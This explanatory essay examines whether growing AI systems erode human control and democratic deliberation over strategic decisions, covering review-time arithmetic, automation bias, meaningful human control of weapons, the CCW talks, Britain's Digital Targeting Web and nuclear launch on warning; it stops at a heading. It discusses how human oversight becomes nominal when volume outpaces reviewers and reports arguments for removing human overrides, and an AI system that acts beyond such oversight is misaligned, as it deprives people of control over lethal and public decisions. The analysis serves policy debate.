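# Do growing AI systems erode human control and democratic deliberation over strategic decisions?

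## The claim and the terms it needs

Governments, armies and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to rank options, recommend actions, summarise information and sometimes make the final decision on matters that affect many people. Critics have long argued that, as such systems grow, they erode human control over these decisions and weaken the public deliberation expected in a democracy before it commits to a course of action. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people might understand what their machines had done only after it no longer mattered. Opponents of this criticism expect AI to strengthen both control and deliberation by spreading expert knowledge, catching human mistakes and giving citizens and their representatives more time to debate.

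The criticism makes three claims: fewer people know how decisions are made, democratic decision-making slows down or is bypassed, and people check less and less of what the systems produce. Proving one claim does not prove the other two. For example, an agency may understand its software thoroughly and still approve the output without checking it, and a parliament may have ample time to debate a system that only the supplier can explain.

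### What would count as evidence

The assertion about knowledge gains support where an agency cannot explain a result without its supplier, or where courts and legislators cannot obtain the rules a system applies. It loses support where the rules are public, where outside auditors can reproduce the results, or where laypeople use the software to learn what only specialists knew before. The institution should be compared with how it was before it adopted the system, because expertise was never evenly spread. People trust doctors, lawyers and auditors without following most of their reasons, as the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025) notes in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. Unequal expertise becomes a loss of control when people without it can no longer hold the experts to account.

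In the claim about democratic decision-making, "slow" can refer to two problems, overload and bypass. Overload means that AI slows democratic bodies down because they receive more material and find it harder to understand. Bypass means that parliaments and committees work at their usual pace, but machine-speed decisions are complete before they meet. Growing backlogs and longer intervals between a proposal and a vote would be evidence of overload, while shorter intervals after the arrival of AI would be evidence against it. Bypass would be supported by decisions that took effect before anyone with authority could examine them, and undermined by a legislature that set the terms beforehand and could halt the system afterwards. The two problems also need different remedies, since good summarising software helps an overloaded committee but does very little for one that needs three weeks to convene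 when the decision takes three seconds.

In *AI and Democratic Citizenship*, Benedetta Giovanola (2026) draws on a taxonomy of political AI risks by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. It includes an "epistemic flood", meaning so much plausible but unreliable content that citizens, journalists, parties and public institutions cannot verify it. This is a worry about overload, whereas Wiener's worry about machines that outpace their operators is about bypass.

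Both complaints concern deliberation, which means public reasoning by citizens or their representatives before a binding decision. Much oversight, by contrast, happens after the decision. Parliamentary oversight is a legislature's power to obtain information, question ministers, hold inquiries and change the law. Administrative oversight comes from auditors, ombudsmen, regulators and an agency's own reviewers. A decision made without any deliberation can still face strict oversight, sometimes years later, which may repair the damage or only establish who caused it.

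The share of AI outputs that people overrule is a poor measure of how well they check the system, because it can be near zero either when the system is excellent or when reviewers are inattentive. To tell these cases apart, someone has to count the errors independently and then measure how many of them the reviewers caught.

The claim is also about "growing" systems. A harmful or unlawful rule does harm on paper forms as well as in software, so the criticism holds as stated only if the system's size contributed to the harm, for example because it had more cases than the staff could read or more code than anyone could follow.

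### Which decision, and who makes it

A strategic decision commits a state or large institution to a course that affects many people and is hard to reverse. With AI, the term can refer to the decision to adopt a system or to the decisions the system then produces. Suppose a ministry buys software to screen benefit claims. The purchase, along with the thresholds the ministry sets and the caseworkers it lets go, is one strategic decision. The software then produces thousands of decisions about individual claimants, few of which anyone would call strategic. Parliament may debate the purchase without ever seeing a claim, while the caseworkers who see claims all day have no say in the purchase. People can therefore keep control at one level and lose it at the other, and the individual decisions can add up to a policy that nobody chose. Military warning is an exception to this division, because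 a single output may feed directly into a decision about war.

Software is used in such decisions in two ways. A decision-support system ranks, recommends or summarises while a person formally decides. An automated decision takes effect without a person judging the individual case. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) distinguishes the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people might be able to make a president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to do so. Moor warns, "To delegate decision making power is to delegate control." Decision support formally leaves that power with the official, but if the official accepts every recommendation, the arrangement works as an automated decision and Moor's warning applies.

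Engineers and lawyers describe the official's place in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in data and produces an output. A human in the loop approves each output before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system run and can intervene. A human over the loop sets the goals and reviews the results in bulk. None of these terms specifies what the person knows or has time to do, so some critics demand meaningful human control. Under that standard, people must be able to understand, direct and answer for what a system does.

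### Review time and automation bias

How much a reviewer can do depends first on arithmetic. Review time is the time a person has for each output:

review time = (reviewers × working hours) ÷ outputs

Suppose an office has ten reviewers who each work eight hours, which gives them 4,800 minutes in total. If the system produces 100 outputs in that time, each gets 48 minutes, enough to open the file, look up the rule and call someone. If it produces 10,000, each gets 29 seconds. The reviewers are as diligent as before, and the office can still truthfully report that a person approves every output, but it would need 1,000 reviewers to get back to 48 minutes each. The formula also shows that growth is harmless if the reviewers' total hours increase by at least the same factor as the outputs, because review time per output then doesn't fall.

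The office could instead move its staff over the loop and have them read a random 100 of the 10,000 outputs properly. This would protect the policy as a whole better than it protects individuals, because sampling catches common faults more reliably than rare ones. If one output in ten is wrong, the sample will almost certainly include some errors. But if one in a thousand is wrong, ten people are affected, and the sample has less than a one-in-ten chance of including any of their cases.

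Ronni Rosenberg (1980) argued in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that people who use the output of a large and complex system must either redo the work the computer was supposed to spare them or accept the result uncritically. A reviewer can also test the weak points of an answer without rebuilding it, but that takes time, and 29 seconds leaves hardly any.

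Giovanola describes automation bias as excessive trust in a machine's output that persists even when independent judgment or contrary evidence calls for scrutiny. A doctor who agrees with a machine's correct reading of an X-ray does not show this bias, however quickly they agree. A clerk who has half a minute per file and approves everything may not show it either, because they may never have seen the evidence that should have raised doubt. Extra reviewers would help the clerk, but they might not help someone who has the contrary document on the desk and still defers to the machine. Experiments on automation bias try to isolate this second failure. Giovanola also connects habitual reliance on machines with gradual disempowerment, the idea that people lose influence over their institutions through many small acts of delegation.

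### Wiener in 1960, Weizenbaum in 1972 and 1976

Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued that a machine can escape its makers' control by being faster than they are, even if it is no cleverer. He rejected the inference that people can always interfere with machines because they built them. People may not understand what a machine is doing until it has finished, so their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". His modest evidence was that programs that learned checkers from the record of their own games could, after ten to twenty hours, beat the people who wrote them, with tactics and even weightings of strategy that nobody had foreseen.

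The article's more durable point is that the power to stop a machine is useless to an operator who does not know when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients cannot stand, even though their muscles may be sound, because they no longer sense their body's position. A human on the loop with a working stop button but no intelligible display is in the same state. In another example, a bottle factory runs at maximum productivity until its owner is bankrupt, because the owner learns six months too late that production should have stopped. Since the delay there is in the owner's knowledge and nothing happens at machine speed, the argument extends from missiles to slow administrative systems that do harm for months before anyone notices.

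Wiener concluded that where people cannot interfere once a machine has begun to act, they must make certain beforehand that the goal they give it is the one they want and not "a colorful imitation of it". People then exercise control mainly when they decide whether to adopt the machine. His conclusion can also be read as a political argument for long deliberation before that decision. It applies less to actions that can be undone, such as a welfare payment, than to those that cannot, such as a missile launch.

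Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had written the early conversation program ELIZA, thought that Wiener's prediction had already come true. He attributed this to size and staff turnover more than to speed. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) wrote that teams of programmers build gigantic systems over many years, and that most of the programmers have left by the time the systems are used. No single person or small team then understands the inner workings. Institutions end up deciding by "rules and criteria no one knows explicitly", and the rules become immune to change, because any substantial alteration may break a system on which too many people depend. He also thought that people lose responsibility for the results, and wrote that "No human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says.'" Weizenbaum had in mind the target-selection systems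 of the Vietnam War and the Pentagon's war games. The article names them but documents no particular decision that came out of them, so it offers a mechanism to test against later cases more than a finding.

Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, has a chapter on incomprehensible programs and warns about dependence on computers. In a passage quoted in Rough Type's *Eliza's world*, he writes that a computer becomes indispensable when nobody can remove it "without fatally impairing the whole structure". A decision to adopt a computer system, which an agency could have reversed in the first year, may therefore become strategic by the tenth without another vote.

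The book also contains a second argument, which is easy to confuse with the first. In lines that *The Limits of Computation* reproduces, Weizenbaum wrote that computers can make judicial and psychiatric judgments but "ought not be given such tasks", since even their correct answers would rest "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". This objection would apply even to a small program that everyone understood.

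In a 1979 lecture that Rosenberg quotes, Weizenbaum said that incomprehensibility "is not a necessary property of even huge computer systems". A large program stays intelligible if it implements a robust theory. His 1972 examples were Dendral, for chemistry, and Mathlab, for applied mathematics. Apart from programming errors, a user who thinks Mathlab is wrong is disagreeing with a piece of mathematics and can argue the point. The military systems were patchworks of techniques that worked, but no theory explained why. Much of today's AI resembles those patchworks, since developers train it on data and even its successes often come with no explanation that a user could contest.

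Whether a system is comprehensible also depends on who has to understand it. Rosenberg observed that an airline reservation system may be perfectly clear to the clerk who uses it daily and baffling to the analyst who has to modify it. It is more useful to ask whether the people accountable for a system understand the parts they are accountable for than to say that "nobody understands" it, which is nearly always too hasty.

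### The case that AI strengthens control

Defenders of AI in public decisions point to the weaknesses of existing institutions, where officials tire and make mistakes, expert advice is expensive, and legislators have more paper than they can read. An AI assistant can spread knowledge more widely by explaining a tax bill to a backbencher or a tenants' association. Giovanola sets out the risks at length but gives equal space to the benefits, citing public-sector assistants that cut administrative work while people keep oversight, and AI-supported deliberation that helps cities and citizens' assemblies in Europe and beyond turn large volumes of public input into usable decisions. On this view, the growth of AI does not by itself erode human control or deliberation, because the same capabilities produce both harm and benefit, and choices about design, deployment and governance determine which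 a country gets.

Software can also make review more manageable. Suppose it screens the invented office's 10,000 outputs and picks out the 100 most likely to contain errors. The ten reviewers again have 48 minutes for each output they check. The reliability of the review then depends largely on the 9,900 outputs that the software passed, so someone has to know how often it misses an error. Measuring that rate occasionally is far less work than reading every file.

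In a bolder version, the question is whether a person should have the last word. Moor treated a computer's competence as an empirical matter, to be judged by its record of decisions and, where the record is unclear, by the justifications it offers. His example was MYCIN, a program of more than 200 rules that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its advice. Experts accepted 75 per cent of its recommendations in a preliminary evaluation. Moor even rejected the maxim that people must always be able to override a computer. If computers drove cars far more safely than people, and accidents rose sharply whenever a passenger took over, he argued, there would be a moral case for removing the override. Lange sets out the general form of this reasoning, which philosophers call the track-record argument. If a source is reliably more accurate than you are, mixing your own judgment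 with its verdict will tend to lower your accuracy, so you should replace your judgment with the verdict. Computers had beaten experts at very little when Moor wrote, but Lange can cite AI that reads medical images more accurately than doctors in some cases.

Lange nonetheless rejects full replacement. A strong record can make a system look infallible, and an opaque system gives none of the signs, such as hesitation or a visible gap in reasoning, that show people when a human expert is beyond their competence. He proposes that users defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, except when the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not take into account. This rule is sound for a doctor with an hour to decide,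 but it presupposes a user who still has independent reasons and the time to consult them, and the criticism is that large systems will erode both.

The track-record argument also needs a track record, which Moor saw is hard to get for some kinds of decision. A bet on a horse has a clear standard, since the horse wins or it does not. The choice of a career has a fuzzy one, so we have to rely on the quality of the reasons instead of a tally of right answers. Strategic decisions are mostly like the choice of a career. We have no large set of comparable wars or welfare reforms with known correct answers, and people disagree partly about what a good outcome would be. On that question Moor made his one firm prohibition, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are or which of them come first.

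## Meaningful human control as a proposed standard

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. In March 2013 the British government promised Parliament that its weapon systems would always remain under human control. Article 36 replied in a paper the next month that the promise meant little until ministers explained what kind of control they had in mind, and asked them to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks.

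Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out the reasoning in a 2016 briefing paper for the group. Hardly anyone accepts a machine that applies force with no human control, or would say that a person controls an attack just by pressing a button when a computer prompts them, without knowing what is going on. "Meaningful" refers to what that person lacks. Roff and Moyes preferred it to "appropriate" and "effective" because they thought the first depended too much on context and the second was too concerned with results. The words "individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful", because without them a commander could approve a month of strikes in one morning and claim to have controlled them all.

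### The Geneva talks

States took the question to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. They held a first informal meeting in Geneva in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts two years later. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the experts did agree in 2023 that states should limit the types of target a weapon may engage and the duration and scope of its operations, train operators properly, and not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law. Later that year, the parties told the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025).

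During the drafting, a second formula, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", emerged alongside Article 36's. The chair submitted a background paper on it, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. At consultations before the March 2026 session, one delegation wanted to prohibit systems that did not allow for one or the other, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Some participants complained that the draft had lost agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. That complaint probably matters more than the choice of adjective, since a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do has little control over it under any formula. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as a UN (2026) transcript shows.

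Ten days earlier, António Guterres, the UN's secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, who heads the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), had renewed their 2023 call for a ban by 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes their warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target humans.

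At a review conference that ran into the early hours of 21 November, the parties gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They postponed deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is over. They also did not settle which weapons to ban and which to regulate. Some states objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told reporters that the parties had settled on "elaborate" instead, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

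JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia led the resistance to binding rules. The US favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss government called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the law professor Ziegler (2026) was less enthusiastic in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

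Armies continued to field AI while diplomats talked. The talks were slow because the convention gives each state a veto and some powerful states did not want a treaty. They would have been slow for any weapon those states valued, so this history does not prove that AI has outpaced democratic decision-making. AI contributed to the bypass of that process mainly because it changed quickly during the delay.

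The talks also leave a gap. UN guidance, as JURIST reports it, defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Software that proposes targets for an officer to approve falls outside that definition, however little the officer does. Yet much of the current worry is about such software. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes armed forces that use AI to pick targets, choose the kind of force and assess the risk to civilians. A treaty could therefore ban fully autonomous weapons without covering the button-presser Roff and Moyes had in mind.

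### What the officer must know

The first detailed account of the standard came from two American defence analysts, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They named three elements:

- The operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
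- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

Much of this control takes place long before anyone fires. If nobody tested a weapon in bad weather, its operator cannot make up for that during an attack. Horowitz and Scharre also cautioned against idealising the past as a time when soldiers saw every target and understood every consequence. Bomber crews in the Second World War often had little idea where their bombs would land. If a proposed standard would rule out weapons that armies have long used lawfully, its supporters should at least say so. Horowitz and Scharre left open whether meaningful human control adds a new duty to the law of war or only describes what people need in order to obey existing law. Russia and most other states disagreed on the same question in Geneva eleven years later.

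The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven went further in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person can be responsible for an action even if they could not have done otherwise, provided that the process behind the action responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned each of these two requirements into a condition on technology.

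The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system that meets this condition would have behaved differently if the facts had been different in a way that mattered morally. Here "system" includes both the software and the people and procedures around it.

Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An engineer who knows the software but doesn't realize they could be held responsible for a strike does not meet the condition, and neither does an officer who expects to answer for the strike but knows nothing about the software.

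*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the monitoring group Airwars, tells a fictional story that is useful for testing these. An army watches a town across the border. Its algorithms scan satellite images for unusual activity and in one month flag twelve sites as potential targets. At one of them, unmarked trucks come and go from a disused community centre. Suppose, beyond what the story says, that an officer must approve or reject each site, and that the trucks are bringing food.

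Tracking can be checked by comparing two cases, one in which the trucks carry rockets and one in which the same trucks carry rice. The software flags the building in both cases because it reacts to a change in traffic. It does not respond on its own to whether the enemy is using the building for war, which is the reason that matters. The whole arrangement may still respond to that reason if the officer can order another look, learns that the trucks carry rice and removes the building from the list. If the officer would approve the target in both cases, tracking has failed even though an officer signed the form.

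Tracing depends on what the officer knows about the list. The officer meets the condition if they know that the software measures movement and not cargo, that it is wrong about one site in four in towns like this one, and that an inquiry would call them to account. The condition is not met if the supplier withholds the error rate and the officer takes "flagged" to mean "confirmed". Many people could then be blamed after the strike, but none of them would have both understood the risk and accepted responsibility for it.

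As a system flags more sites, officers have less time to review each one. Three officers working an eight-hour day can spend two hours on each of twelve sites. If the algorithms flag 1,200 sites, each gets 72 seconds. The software is no harder to understand than before and the officers are just as answerable, so tracing may still be formally satisfied. Tracking probably is not, because nobody can find out about the rice in 72 seconds. Israel's Lavender system, which marked people in Gaza as targets, raised this problem with lists of thousands of names.

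The account does not require a person to approve each action, and a system can fail both conditions even with a person in the loop. A weapon could satisfy both with nobody in the loop if its designers had built in the right responses and a commander understood its limits.

Its weak point is the phrase "relevant reasons", because people in the same chain of command have different ones. The pilot wants to get home, the general wants to move quickly, and the legislature has passed laws to protect civilians. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio addressed this problem in a 2020 paper on self-driving cars, which ranked reasons from a driver's immediate intentions to the distant plans and values of a society. The ranking gives each reason a place, but somebody still has to decide which prevails when they conflict. In a democracy that is partly a job for legislators, and they can do it only if they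 know enough about the system to set terms for it in advance.

### "Appropriate" and "context-appropriate"

Neither of the two governments that have written most on the subject in English has adopted Article 36's phrase as its rule. The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the directive requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

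The American wording differs from Article 36's in two ways. A commander can exercise judgment once, in advance, over where, when and why to use a weapon, whereas control suggests continuing influence over what the weapon does. "Appropriate" also sets no minimum level of judgment. American diplomats told the Geneva group in 2018 that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that less direct human involvement is sometimes better. The directive does require senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from that review, even if their software finds and ranks the candidate targets.

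In its 2022 policy, Britain promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this may mean a person supervising in real time or people setting the system's operating limits beforehand. "Involvement" is a weaker term than "judgment", since a person can be involved in a decision without judging anything. A later Ministry of Defence publication, JSP 936 of November 2024, uses "appropriate human oversight", as The Cove notes, so Britain now uses more than one formula. In 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

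All three standards could allow a commander to send a drone to circle over ten square kilometres of open desert for two hours and attack any air-defence radar that switches on. The American directive allows this if the weapon has passed its tests and senior review. The British policy allows it because the commander has set the area, the time and the type of target. Supporters of meaningful human control could accept it, provided the commander has good reason to think there are no civilians near the radars.

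In the other case, the officer has 72 seconds for each site. The American directive treats the weapon as semi-autonomous because a person has selected the target, so it does not require senior review, though the general duty to allow appropriate judgment still applies. A British minister could truthfully say that there is human involvement because a person approves every target. The arrangement clearly fails only the standard of meaningful human control. The milder wordings can therefore bring more scrutiny to the drone in the desert than to the list, even though strikes based on the list seem far more likely to kill civilians.

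### Objections and replies

Critics most often complain that the standard is vague. After more than a decade of use, nobody can say how many seconds, what kind of display or how much training meaningful control requires, and a state that wants to go on as before can declare its practice meaningful. Rival standards face the same complaint. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*, for example, finds the British formula too vague to mean anything.

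Defenders can answer that law depends on open-ended terms. Soldiers must take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" harm to civilians, and no treaty puts a number on either. Cases, manuals and argument gave those words their meaning. The reply is fair, but it assumes that someone outside the military can examine the cases. Courts have had generations to work out what a reasonable driver does, whereas targeting decisions are mostly secret, so "meaningful" may never become clearer than it was when states adopted it. European Union rules on human oversight exempt military AI, but courts can at least interpret their terms when they hear a complaint. For weapons, the better remedy is to ask for measurable information, such as the error rate, the review time and the number of proposed targets that officers reject.

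Other critics doubt that control is the right goal, however precisely it is defined. The philosopher Linda Eggert, among others, has called for rethinking the standard. Campaigners usually give three reasons for human control, and each is open to objection. They want attacks to be lawful, but people commit war crimes with weapons they fully control. They want someone to be responsible, but an officer who approves a machine's list of targets may take blame that belongs to the supplier or the general. They also want to respect the dignity of the people attacked, but it is hard to see how an officer does that by approving a strike with little attention.

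Defenders of meaningful human control can answer the objections about lawfulness and responsibility more easily than the one about dignity. On lawfulness, they need only say that control is necessary, since nobody supposed it was sufficient. On responsibility, they can point to the tracing condition, which an uninformed officer fails, so applying the standard properly would expose the scapegoating. On dignity, they can say that a human being should at least consider whether another ought to die, but that argument calls for real consideration, so it counts against a rushed approval nearly as much as against a machine that acts alone.

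The strongest practical objection is that human control can make outcomes worse, because soldiers are frightened, tired and sometimes vengeful. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do, partly because a robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that all non-combatants deserve dignity and respect.

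Speed creates a similar problem. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers five kilometres in under 17 seconds, so a ship whose crew must deliberate may not survive. Navies accepted this long ago, and automatic air-defence systems that react faster than an operator, such as Britain's Phalanx gun, have been in service for over 20 years. One estimate in a research note by POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, put them in 89 countries.

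Enemark's *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to Parliament, traces the disagreement over autonomy to two ideas of what it means to be ethical. Supporters look at results and expect machines to produce better ones, while opponents look at who is deciding and hold that only human beings can make moral decisions. If this account is right, more data will not settle the disagreement, because opponents would think even a machine with a perfect record incapable of making moral decisions.

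The argument from results is strongest for a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea, where almost nothing else moves so fast and there are few bystanders. It is much weaker for a list of buildings in a town, where the facts that matter are about people's purposes. Accidents have happened both when crews misread a correct machine and when they trusted a mistaken one. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. In 2003 an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the crew accepted the classification and killed both airmen. More time with better information might have helped in either case.

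Many defenders of meaningful human control accept the automated naval gun because people have decided in advance what it may shoot at, where and for how long. They object to extending that acceptance to target selection in general, for which nobody has yet shown a comparable record.

### The Digital Targeting Web

Britain can try its wording on the Digital Targeting Web, which it is now building to link sensors, software and weapons across the army, navy and air force. According to a POST briefing, it will be a series of connected systems and should allow commanders to make and execute targeting decisions faster. The first elements are due in 2026. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* describes the army's contribution, ASGARD, as part of a plan to make the force "ten times more lethal".

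On 13 November 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on slides about the programme that read "autonomous by default, human by exception". It is unclear from the slogan alone which tasks it covers. Automating the transfer of radar readings between computers is harmless, unlike automating the choice of whom to kill. If the slogan does extend to targeting, the system would call people in only for unusual cases, which would put them on or over the loop.

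Such an arrangement could comply with Britain's 2022 policy, because people would have set the operating limits. Whether they have meaningful control depends heavily on who decides what counts as an exception. If commanders list the exceptions beforehand, such as every strike within 500 metres of a school, they keep control over the cases that worry them most. But if the software refers only low-confidence cases, no person sees its high-confidence mistakes. A strike on the community centre full of rice would go ahead without human review if the model classed it as a target with 97 per cent confidence.

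Official documents for the programme are consistent with the slides but add some safeguards. The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) tells companies to "Assume automation; prove trust" and to design for "machine-speed operations". It also asks for explainable processes and audit trails that nobody can alter. An audit trail would help an inquiry trace a bad strike to the people behind it, which many paper systems do not. But it helps only after the strike, and an explanation is of little use to an officer without time to read it.

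Ukraine's DELTA system, which POST lists among similar initiatives, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, by the Ukrainian government's count. An army would need 250 officers on eight-hour shifts to give each strike one hour of a single officer's attention. The true figure would be higher, since the count leaves out failed strikes and targets that officers rejected. A country at war might well find 250 people, but it is less likely to do so if it bought the software to save staff and time.

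Specialists disagree about how much of this is new. UK Defence Journal reports on a study in which one senior policymaker called modern targeting policy "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. The study nonetheless warns that goals such as a set number of targets in a set time risk "excising the human perceptions, judgements, reactions and ingenuity" that win wars. This is a military argument for human judgment, made by people who do not want to slow the army down. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the London defence institute RUSI, observes that the organisational and human side of targeting has received far less attention than the technology. The programme may also be late. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* lists complicated organisation, funding trouble and a lack of outcome measures among the obstacles.

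Outside advice on ethics has meanwhile declined. The ministry's ethics advisory panel on AI last met in December 2025, according to the Bureau. The Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) show that on 4 December officials still described the panel as "highly relevant", had yet to confirm its future chair, and presented plans to update the policy on responsible AI. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reports that the ministry has replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group. The ministry therefore still takes advice, but a group of AI experts may ask different questions from an ethics panel. Although the old panel could not have stopped a weapon, it was useful because it could ask awkward questions while officials could still change the design.

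Parliament's Defence Committee was hearing evidence on the programme in July 2026, so Parliament has not been shut out. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) also argued publicly for limits a month before the Bureau's story. But the promise of human involvement is government policy, not statute, so ministers can change it without a vote. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, they are already re-examining it, and some officials want human involvement to become optional. Al Carns, as armed forces minister, told the paper that there must be a human in the loop, but also that "you must have the ability to take the human out of the loop" when circumstances require it.

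## Nuclear warning computers and launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors indicate an enemy attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Cold War planners considered it because the enemy knows where land-based missile silos are, so a president who waits for the first explosions may lose most of those missiles. However, nobody can recall a missile in flight, so firing on a false warning starts a nuclear war.

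American officials argued about launch on warning for two decades before adopting a version of it. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, has collected the declassified records. In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, called firing on warning "the best military answer" to one kind of Soviet attack, but "politically unacceptable". By October 1979 the American war plan included an option to launch the land-based Minuteman missiles while under attack.

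Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, valued the option to launch on warning as a deterrent. Soviet generals could not count on destroying missiles that might already have been launched, even if no president ever meant to fire them. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, had called the practice "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis. William Odom, a military officer on Carter's national security staff, advised cancelling the option. He thought the warning systems were not good enough and that the American missiles would mostly hit silos the Soviets had already emptied.

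### The minutes available

American missile warning begins with satellites that detect the heat of a rocket motor. Radars then track the missile, which gives officers two kinds of physical evidence to compare. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described three levels of conference for assessing a warning. Duty officers at four command posts discussed unusual data in a "missile display conference". NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command, ran the warning centre in Colorado, and if its commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers. Only a "missile attack conference" included the president.

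Officials could assess a warning within minutes. In March 1980 the track of a Soviet test missile seemed to threaten Alaska and Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that he joined the assessment call within a minute and that it ended after five minutes. The president would then have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to a memoir by the former CIA director Robert Gates, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The research institute RAND estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles needed about seven minutes after the order to reach high altitude.

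If assessment takes six minutes and launch seven, what remains for the president depends on how the warning arrives:

| Attack and source of warning | Minutes of warning | Minutes left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles, satellite warning | 25–30 | 12–17 |
| Land-based missiles, radar warning only | 15 | 2 |
| Submarine missiles aimed at command posts | 3.5 | None |

These sums are rough because the estimates come from different years and the stages can overlap. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, estimated that the launch takes three minutes at most, which would give the president a few more minutes. This caveat doesn't apply to the last row, since a 1981 Pentagon study found no combination of systems and procedures fast enough to assess an attack, decide and send the order in 3.5 minutes.

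On 3 October 1979, the Pentagon woke Colonel Odom at four in the morning to report a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he recalls wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The radar had in fact detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but Congress cannot assemble in 17 minutes, so launch on warning bypasses it completely. The Constitution's drafters partly allowed for this. James Madison's notes of the 1787 convention record that the wording was meant to leave the president free to repel sudden attacks. Under launch on warning, however, the president's only evidence of an attack comes from sensors and computers.

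A 1978 Pentagon study raised the concern that even the president might be bypassed. To rely on launch on warning, the government would need a way to transfer authority quickly to "a properly briefed and survivable figure" if communications with the president failed. The president and every potential successor would also have to know the assessment systems thoroughly. The study concluded that a president could decide in a few minutes but that policy should not require it.

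### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

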